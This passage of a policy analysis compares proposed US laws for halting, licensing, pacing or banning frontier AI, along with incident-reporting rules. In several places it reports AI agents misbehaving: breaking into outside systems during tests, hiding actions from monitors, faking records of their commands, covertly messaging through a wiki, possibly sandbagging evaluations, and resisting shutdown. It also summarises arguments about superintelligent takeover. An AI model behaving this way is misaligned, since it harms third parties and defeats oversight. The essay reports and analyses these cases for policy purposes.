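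In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

**Company charters.** Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed licensing AI companies as well as their models. Her National AI Charter Act is a framework, not yet a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would decide whether any AI company valued at $1 billion or more could do business, while smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. They would have to seek approval again every 10 years. High-risk systems would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could directly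 order a shutdown.

Under the framework, executives of chartered companies would sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury. Much of the framework goes beyond safety. Chartered companies could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them, and their boards would need union and public-interest members. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear how many businesses would need a charter.

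Under the draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. According to Baker Botts, the danger would have to be foreseeable, near-term and large enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt. It would also have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model's escape from its developer. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has yet caused harm on that scale, but the department would not have to wait for such harm, because the bill's test concerns what a model might do.

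### A model that might help disable a power grid

Suppose a large developer's engineers use its new model to write software. In tests, the model helps a hired intruder shut down a simulated power grid in three attempts out of ten. The testers disagree about whether the attacks would work on a real grid and how far the intruder would have got without the model. Nobody outside the company can use the model, but someone could still steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could attack something itself, as OpenAI's unreleased model did in July.

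Under MONITOR, the developer could not release the model without approval, so officials would not have to rush to block it. But the requirement covers only release, so the engineers could keep using the model. Officials would need a separate power to stop them, and the requirement would not protect the model from theft.

SAFE AI would handle the case best once it was fully in force. Government evaluators inside the company would test the model before the engineers began using it, and a standard against helping with attacks on infrastructure could keep it out of use. For roughly the first 18 months, though, the Commerce Secretary would have only the emergency power. The danger here is clearly serious, but hard to call immediate while the evidence is disputed and no outsider has access. If convinced, the Secretary could issue an order at once. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has proposed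 a state shutdown power with a similar difficulty. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that it would require an imminent danger that the developer "cannot or will not contain".

The AI Kill Switch Act could not stop the model. Homeland Security could act only after one of four kinds of incident, such as a costly blackout or an attempt by the model to hide its actions from a monitor. No such incident has happened, and the successful attacks took place in structured testing, which the bill excludes. The bill also covers only technology that a company offers to others and that earned it at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Read literally, that could exclude even a newly released model, since it would have had no sales the year before. The bill lets Homeland Security redefine the covered companies and technology, but not what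 counts as an incident.

The bill might not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face either, as Broadband Breakfast points out, because the attack began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model. But the bill could cover misbehaviour well short of a catastrophe during ordinary use, such as a public model concealing its actions from its monitors.

Jayapal's charters could be the fastest of the five, because an inspector could order the shutdown directly. The shutdown might take minutes if the company had kept its shutdown system working. The framework would also keep the model off the market until the company had shown that it was safe. But the published outline doesn't specify what evidence an inspector would need or whether the shutdown power extends to a model in private use. If suspicion were enough, inspectors would stop this model, along with many harmless ones.

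Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to stop the model, and it could easily show how large the damage might be. A joint American and Canadian task force estimated that the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States cost the American economy between $4 billion and $10 billion. The draft also lists a cyberattack among its causes. But the department would struggle to prove that the risk was near-term, and the developer could call the doubtful testers as witnesses. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within days or hours in urgent cases, but a contested hearing over technical evidence could take weeks, and the engineers might use the model throughout.

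### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Politico published a leaked copy of Anthropic's draft bill in October. In response, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Under the draft, a judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or to the independent evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

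Under the draft, no other federal agency could suspend a model, and the draft aims to keep state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not set standards for what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to change the test in the law if it proved too narrow.

Anthropic has clear reasons to want a judge involved. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, and the Commerce Department's controls took two of its models offline. Hashim quotes a criticism by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, that the company feared rules against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. Anthropic may well be protecting itself, but a hostile official could use the power to halt a model against any company, so a court would be a useful check.

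Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the draft's language on overriding other laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. According to Hashim, Cimino also suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems. Common Dreams reports that on 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation that included independent testing and government authority to block models deemed unsafe. This aim is broader than the leaked draft's, but an outline does not settle who must go to court or what they must prove.

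Hashim's criticism seems right about speed. In June officials cut off a model before answering questions, whereas under the draft the model would keep running while they made their case. It is less clear that the draft would weaken the government in a long dispute. A court could find that export law never allowed the June controls, but a developer could not easily argue that a judge lacked the authority to stop a model under a law written to allow such orders.

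A court can also review an order after it takes effect. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the order stays in force during the appeal. Congress could combine this with Anthropic's idea by letting the Commerce Department halt a model with an order that lapses after a few days unless a judge extends it. The judge could weigh the harm on both sides. The company would lose a few days of business if the order was mistaken, and a dangerous model would not stay available while lawyers prepared.

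### The case against licensing

The most familiar complaint about licensing is that it causes delay. In 1962, Congress ended automatic approval of new drugs and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman reported in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year then fell by more than half, with little sign that the remaining ones were better. People may have died waiting for drugs that would have helped them. Officials have a reason to err on the side of delay, since newspapers report the harm from drugs they approve but rarely the harm from drugs they delay.

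Peltzman's critics answered that the decline had begun before 1962 and that losing drugs that did not work did no harm. The FDA's later review of older drugs partly supports them, since it found about three in ten of the products it ruled on ineffective. Congress also shortened the wait for approval by letting the FDA, from 1992, charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines. Typical approval times fell from about two years to about one by the end of the decade. But deadlines can make reviewers careless. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

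A year-long review would be too long for AI models that developers replace within months. A fixed 60-day wait would delay each model but wouldn't make releases less frequent, because developers could work on the next model while officials tested the last one. Hospitals and software companies would still wait longer for better tools to find weaknesses in their own systems, and a foreign rival that faced no wait would gain two months.

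Licensing can also protect established companies from competition. NuScale, an American company that designs small nuclear reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which approved the design in 2020 after more than three years. Some of that money paid for engineering the company needed anyway, but few start-ups could raise it. An AI licensing system would probably cost much less, and the main bills exempt small developers. A company just growing large enough to challenge OpenAI or Google would be most at risk, because it would need its first licence while its rivals already knew the officials and the paperwork.

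Supporters of licensing often point to the same industries. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, compared AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which must all accept public conditions before they can operate, and said AI companies "should be no different", according to Broadband Breakfast. But nuclear engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave when a pump fails, and drug companies can compare patients who took a medicine with patients who did not. Nobody has an equally good method for predicting what an AI model will do after release, so it is harder to justify either a licence or a refusal, and the official who decides has more room for personal judgement.

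Officials could use that room to reward friends and punish critics. Jayapal's proposal is especially vulnerable to this because Congress itself would vote on the largest companies. Early American states similarly chartered each bank through a separate act of the legislature, and New York politicians used charters to favour their allies. In 1838 New York passed a law letting anyone who met set conditions open a bank. National banks now get their charters from a federal office that applies general rules, which would be a better model for AI companies than a vote in Congress.

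Favouritism is a risk even without licensing, since officials published no test for their June demands on Anthropic and OpenAI. Under a licensing law, a determined president could still press an agency to refuse a critic's model, but if the law required written reasons and allowed an appeal, the critic could challenge the refusal in court. The danger is greatest if the law's test is vague, because a judge then has little to compare the decision with.

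The Constitution may limit licensing too. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study of restrictions on dangerous AI, argues that an agency must get its authority from Congress, and that requiring approval may raise questions of procedural due process, the right to a fair procedure. It considers an equal protection challenge unlikely.

Free speech is a harder problem, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish encryption code online. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court decided it. An AI developer's claim might be weaker than Bernstein's, because programmers read code to learn how a method works, while hardly anyone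 reads the billions of numbers in a model. A company that only sells access to a model would have an even weaker claim, at least against a rule that targets what the model can do rather than the opinions in its answers.

If courts did treat releasing a model as speech, they might push Congress towards something like Anthropic's draft. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof and must, within a short, fixed time, either issue a licence or go to court. A law that made developers prove their models safe and set no deadline for the government's answer would fail both requirements. Congress could reduce the risk of a court striking down the law by giving officials 30 or 60 days to decide and then making them justify a refusal to a judge.

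### Why a stop order cannot recall a published model

A halting order works best on a model that runs only on computers its developer controls. Customers send questions and get answers over the internet, but never have a copy of the model. If the developer switches off its servers, everyone loses access at once, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the parameters set during training. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own or rented computers. An order could make the developer take the files off its website, but the developer could not switch off copies that other people had already made, because those run without its servers. Users can also train the model further to remove its safeguards.

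Model weights are easy to copy. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Running the largest models takes expensive hardware, so officials could try to get cloud companies to refuse to run them. That would slow some users, but it would not affect anyone with suitable machines or a foreign supplier.

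The AI Kill Switch Act mostly concerns models that a company provides through a hosted or similar service. The bill would have Homeland Security consider how developers make weights available when it updates its definitions, but changing the definitions would not let a developer control a model running on someone else's computer. Even the bill's milder steps, such as slowing the model or disabling an ability, work only if the company is running the model.

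When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, officials can act effectively only before release. This is the strongest case for licensing, but also the one in which the developer can most easily claim to be publishing speech. A compromise would require approval only for publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, and rely on quick orders to halt models that stay on company servers. A thief could still publish a model that its developer never meant to release.

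## Slowing AI development, or banning superintelligence

A licence or a halting order covers one model at a time, so a company that obeys it can start training a more capable one the next day. Some people want to limit AI development as a whole. The milder proposals would slow it down, which their supporters call pacing, and the strictest would ban building superintelligence.

Much of the debate concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop better AI. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, an introduction to an essay from the think tank Institute for Progress, says the biggest question about pacing is whether to curb it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from projects where people still do almost all the work to ones where AI does all of it. A law curbing it would have to say how much automation is too much,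 or limit something easier to define.

### What a speed limit could measure

| What the law limits | What an inspector would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip counts, electricity use and records of training runs | Better methods get more out of the same chips |
| Growth in capability | Each new model's scores on the tests the last one took | Nobody knows the score until after training |
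| AI's share of the research | Logs of which experiments AI began and which a person approved | Companies can count the share in very different ways |
| Time between generations | The date training ended, and who used the new model after that | Companies can make bigger jumps less often |

A limit on computing power is the easiest to check from outside, because large data centres are hard to hide. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, have proposed a blunt one. Their bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*. Companies could still train new models on the chips they already have.

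If Congress capped computing, it might also have to take away a very large share of American developers' chips to slow them much. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that these developers could give up a large share of their chips and lose less ground than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing as the last.

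Growth in capability is closer to what people fear, but harder to measure. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. A growth limit would also reverse companies' usual incentive by making them want their models to score badly. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that testers found OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. An inspector might struggle to distinguish a weak model from a strong one that was deliberately underperforming.

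The third measure depends heavily on definitions, as Anthropic's own figures show. Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), but Anthropic rates it as "leading" only 26% of AI research and development. A law capping AI's share at half would put the company well over the limit by the first count and well under it by the second. Apollo Research wants companies to tell the government how much of this work they have automated, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Being Against Handoverism*. Such reports would have to come before any cap, because officials can't sensibly limit a share that nobody has defined or disclosed.

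Time is the simplest of the four. An inspector needs to know when training ended and whether anyone has used the new model for research since. Someone independent can learn both from the company's access logs, if allowed to read them.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei has made the most detailed proposal of this last kind. Employees of AI companies had already used the phrase "pacing the frontier" as the title of an open letter, which the writer Jasmine Sun, speaking on *ModelTalk*, dates to the end of July.

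In September, Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

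His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting access to their work. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that none of these steps meant halting training.

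On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. Common Dreams describes the last as safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models.

Under the proposed speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This would give people time to study the model first. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

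Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety work. It has also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company says it used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety research. Anthropic's October share prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. The delay was probably real, since a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble, but the prospectus does not show whether the company is keeping to the 14 days.

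A company that waits alone also risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every week it holds back, Rodriguez notes. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A legally required wait would remove that excuse among American companies, because they would all have to wait.

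On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI asked every frontier developer to commit to not building superintelligence if that meant losing control of it. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI's statement has no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body, so an inspector would have nothing to measure.

### What the waiting period would do

The effect of a wait depends on how long a generation takes without it:

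slowdown = (normal cycle + wait) ÷ normal cycle

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* put the recent gap between new models at three to four months and suggested that automation might cut it to one or two months. The table starts with a gap of 120 days, followed by two shorter gaps, the last of which is purely hypothetical.

| Normal cycle | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait | Slowdown |
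|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 180 days | 210 days | 1.5 to 1.75 times |
| 45 days | 105 days | 135 days | 2.3 to 3 times |
| 10 days | 70 days | 100 days | 7 to 10 times |

The wait has a moderate effect at today's speed and a very large one if AI becomes much faster at building AI. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete at most about four generations a year in sequence, however good its models became at research. Anthropic's 14-day wait would lengthen a 120-day cycle by about 12%.

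The actual slowdown would probably be smaller than these figures, which add the full wait to the cycle. During the wait, the previous model could keep doing research, and staff could prepare data and computers they would have had to prepare anyway. If 60 days of a 90-day wait overlapped with such work, the 120-day cycle would become 150 days, a slowdown of 1.25 times.

A company could also use a model before its training is finished. OpenAI says early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex helped improve that model's own training. If the waiting period starts only when training ends, much of the self-improvement could happen before then. Congress could close this gap by applying the rule to any version that outperforms the company's existing models, though someone would then have to test the unfinished versions.

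The exemption for safety work is harder to tighten, because an engineer who asks a new model to make training more stable may be making the next model safer, more capable, or both. And if companies respond to the wait by saving up improvements and making each generation a larger jump, there will be fewer generations a year but not much less progress.

Even a full slowdown might not return AI to its earlier pace. METR staff spent August to October inside Anthropic, and on 5 November, according to Tech Trenches, they reported that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the pace of progress has doubled and a wait slows it by a factor of 1.5 to 1.75, it will still be 14% to 33% faster than before the speed-up, assuming each generation brings the same gain. Andrew Yoon, of the AI safety non-profit CivAI, told TechCrunch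 that the proposed waits were "too fast" and would let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement, as Common Dreams reports. On these figures, he is right about today's pace, but he underrates the rule as protection against a much faster self-improvement loop.

Other critics doubt that such a loop is coming. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises technology writer Ramez Naam's argument that AI can automate only short stretches of research and that each further gain takes more money and computing than the last. In September, Naam also saw no sign of acceleration. METR later did find a speed-up, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. But its evidence came from one company, which supplied the capability index and redacted much of what METR found most informative. If Naam is right that each gain takes more resources,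 a waiting rule would do little harm, because a pause between generations would delay progress less if the loop were already slow.

### How SAFE AI would set limits

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI draft, which does not fix a number of days, would let CAISI require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs used to develop frontier models. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which they think would effectively let it ban fully automated AI research.

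This is more flexible than a fixed wait. If companies began making larger jumps less often, CAISI could limit the size of each jump, and if one measure stopped working, it could switch to another. But officials would first have to choose a measure. According to Mowshowitz, the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people can keep control of AI only if something caps its rate of progress, but he does not know a good way to set such a cap. Companies could also fight for years over what makes oversight meaningful, since a person could formally be in the loop while approving 500 experiments a day without reading them.

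Most of SAFE AI would take effect 18 months after it became law. By then, a company that builds a new generation every 120 days would have built four more. A fixed waiting period needs less preparation, so Congress could start with one and let CAISI replace it later with something better.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, think slowing down is not enough. They announced a bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, set out its two main restrictions:

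1. A temporary pause on advanced AI development, until a new federal department is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models.
2. A permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence.

A person who violated or evaded either restriction could face up to 20 years in prison. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company. The sponsors compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

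The summary does not specify how advanced a system must be before the pause covers it. If the threshold were 10^25 training operations, where the EU presumes systemic risk, the pause would stop work on models the size of the largest Llama model Meta released in 2024. It would then cover many companies well behind the frontier, though a threshold of 10^26 would cover fewer.

Once the pause ended, developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill therefore includes a licensing system for advanced systems that are not powerful enough to be banned.

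The pause has no fixed end date, but the history of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau suggests how long it might last. Congress created the bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. If an AI department moved at the same speed, the pause would last two and a half years. Opponents of AI could try to prolong it by blocking the department's rules, while developers would have a strong reason to help the department get started.

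### The case for a ban

Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let the heads of AI companies make their technology more powerful when they admit that they do not fully understand it and that it is escaping their control. In his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he also says the public should decide, rather than "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Casar complains that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

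The two sponsors also want to hold companies to their promises. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could not make a system safe, and the sponsors say that no company has taken meaningful steps to keep such promises. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which paused its largest training run for a few weeks in the summer, though that was much shorter than the open-ended halt the companies described.

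In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories did. In 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". Both phrases appear in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). This position is easier to defend than a permanent ban because it leaves room for researchers to find a safe way to build superintelligence.

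The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, is more pessimistic. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, set out its argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train an AI until it behaves well rather than writing its aims line by line, and training favours any aims that happen to produce that behaviour. A superintelligence would have options it never had in training, and might then act on those aims in ways nobody wanted. It would also be able to stop people from correcting it, so developers would not get a second attempt. On this argument, it makes no difference which country builds superintelligence first, because the builder would lose control along with everyone else.

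The weakest step is the claim that training will almost certainly produce aims bad enough to be fatal. The July agents support the earlier steps, since they pursued a test score through actions that many recognised as out of bounds. But some agents refused, and developers may learn to make refusal more common. Someone who thinks the institute's conclusion quite unlikely could still support a ban, because the harm would be total and permanent if the conclusion is right.

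Some people inside the AI laboratories support a ban. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors in a statement quoted by Roll Call, but said the problem needs "a more measured approach".

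### Can Congress define superintelligence before it exists?

The summary gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system that met either definition would be illegal. The first covers a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system that could plan and carry out actions to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

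The first definition covers much more than what most people mean by superintelligence. Bostrom's definition requires a system to vastly outperform the best human brains, while this one requires it only to match human performance. The summary does not say whether that means an expert's performance or an average adult's. Today's models already match or beat most people at translation, programming and school examinations. A prosecutor and a company's lawyers could disagree about whether that is a "broad" range of tasks, and nobody should face 20 years in prison over that disagreement.

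The second definition is closer to the real danger, but nobody can safely test for it, because inspectors can't let a system try to overthrow a government. The bill partly deals with this by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Testers can look for these much earlier. But some agents in the July attack made false records of the commands they had run, so under a strict reading of "deceive" the bill might ban existing models.

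In 1995, governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had come to rely on these weapons. The ban can define the weapon by its designer's intent because engineers know what kind of laser they are building. But AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so a company could build a prohibited system unintentionally.

According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Their argument is a good reason to distrust safety certificates, but it also counts against a ban that depends on officials recognising superintelligence. The ban would be easier to enforce if it limited something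 measurable, such as training compute, or prohibited particular activities, such as letting AI build its successor without human approval. Either rule would block some harmless work and miss some dangerous work, but developers would know what was prohibited.

### Would a pause produce safety research?

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so he now thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He meant this as an argument for pacing, but it works nearly as well for a pause, since researchers could keep studying existing models during one.

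A pause would eventually limit research on controlling AI. Methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, and researchers can't find out without building more capable models. Slowing development instead would still give researchers new models to study, but building them would be dangerous. A pause of a year or two would probably leave plenty to learn from existing systems, but a permanent ban would have to be justified on the grounds that nobody should build the later systems at all.

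The summary of the Ban Act includes no requirement that companies spend the pause on safety. They could instead move their engineers to new products, or lay them off if investors lost interest. Anthropic's delay shows that a company can use the time productively, but the figure of 18,000 fixes is the company's own count. The fixes also concern security, which is a different problem from giving a model good aims.

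Pauses in biology research have had mixed results. In 1974 leading scientists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Researchers met in California in February 1975 to work out precautions, and the National Institutes of Health issued safety rules in 1976. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make the flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. Producing a new review process took three years, and scientists still disagree about whether it is strict enough. The scientists in the 1970s had a narrow question, how to keep modified organisms contained, and good reason to answer it quickly. An AI pause would do better with a list of similarly narrow questions and money to answer them. The sponsors' summary includes neither.

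A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in the size of training runs when it ends. Suppose chip supplies let a developer double the computing power it uses for a training run every year. After a two-year pause, it could train a model with four times the computing power, skipping the intermediate model that might have revealed a problem. The new department could reduce this danger by raising the permitted size in stages, since developers would have to submit their plans before training.

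### What waiting would cost

Amodei says his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, delaying AI by even one year would lead to many preventable deaths. Rodriguez replies that stopping work on more powerful AI would leave existing models available, and that scientists and businesses are far from making full use of them. Access to these models would make a pause less harmful, but some cures may need better ones.

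About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. An event that killed all 8 billion people alive would kill more than 1,300 times as many. By this rough calculation, a one-year pause would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of such an event by more than 0.075 percentage points, and the two sides disagree about whether it would.

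Many AI researchers put the total risk far above that. But the calculation depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. A pause might lower the risk by several percentage points if researchers used the time well, have no effect if they didn't, or raise the risk if a more reckless developer took the lead. The argument therefore depends more on whether a pause would work than on how large AI's benefits would be.

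### Amodei's objections to a pause

In his second essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz answers that the American lead over China is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei accepts. ChinaTalk estimates that limiting American developers' inputs would use up some of the lead, but probably not all. Neither shows that the United States could stop development indefinitely, and the Ban Act would start its domestic pause without waiting for other countries to join.

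Mowshowitz's better criticism is that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, or why he expects to notice in time if it can't. Amodei wrote in September that "we still only understand a tiny fraction of what goes on inside these models", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. A promise to stop would be worth more if he named the test result or incident that would make Anthropic stop, and let someone outside the company decide whether it had happened.

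Sanders's answer, as Common Dreams reports it, is that a driver speeding towards a cliff should brake, not merely accelerate less. This analogy is persuasive only to people who already believe that AI development is heading for disaster. Amodei thinks development can continue safely if developers are careful.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If Amodei said yes, his real objection would be about China, and negotiators might one day resolve it. If he said no, his opposition would rest on AI's benefits and his confidence in Anthropic's methods. In September, Amodei called such a global agreement "unlikely", which leaves open whether he would want one.

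## Incident reports, whistleblowers and liability for harm

Congress can also put pressure on AI developers by making them report dangerous incidents, protecting employees who raise concerns, and making developers pay for the harm their models cause. Unlike a licence or a ban, these measures don't require officials to judge in advance which models are safe. But most of them take effect only after something has gone wrong.

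### What companies would have to report

Much of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from the companies' own disclosures. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the AI law think tank LawAI, lists several since the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has admitted that its agents took over a German wiki to use as a covert message board, leaked images from 53 ChatGPT users and broke into a non-public Australian government Medicare portal. Google revealed that Gemini had hacked three companies during tests in May.

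Several bills would make such reports compulsory:

| Proposal | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Resisting shutdown, hiding from a monitor, pursuing unintended goals, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or costs $100 million | 15 days after the company becomes aware | Department of Homeland Security |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Theft of or tampering with model weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control, or deception that raises catastrophic risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in; law enforcement for the 24-hour reports |
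| Anthropic's draft, for outside evaluators | An imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists | 72 hours after completing the assessment | Commerce Department |

Anthropic's draft would also require developers to report major safety incidents. For evaluators, the reporting period would begin only when they complete their assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. On that wording, an evaluator who spotted an imminent danger early in a long assessment would not yet have to report it.

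SAFE AI would require incident reports too, though the sponsors' announcement gives no deadline. New York's RAISE Act will impose 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines from 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Many large developers will therefore soon need a reporting system whatever Congress does.

Under both House bills, the reporting deadline depends on when the company learns of an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has none to report. Anthropic found its models' break-ins only by searching old test records, about three months after the first break-in. FRONTIER would partly address this by requiring large developers to publish how they identify critical incidents and having an auditor check whether they follow that procedure.

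### Whether the Hugging Face attack would have counted

The AI Kill Switch Act might not have required OpenAI to report the attack, for the same reasons that the bill's shutdown power might not have applied. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers only systems that a company offers to others.

It is debatable whether the testing exclusion applies. The House text of the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", so a government lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on their assigned tasks, which made the run "other structured testing", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. The rule about unreleased systems would not cover the few agents that ran on a public model, but the testing exclusion still could.

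Some exclusion for tests is sensible, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and would otherwise have to report every successful test. Congress could limit it to behaviour that stays inside the test environment. A developer would then have to report any model that entered a system whose owner had not agreed to take part in the test.

FRONTIER's July text comes closer to this. Its testing exception covers only deception in evaluations designed to provoke it, not loss of control. The text also applies to models that a company uses only internally. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report by about 23 July, three days after its staff connected their alarm to the intrusion. OpenAI went public on 21 July anyway.

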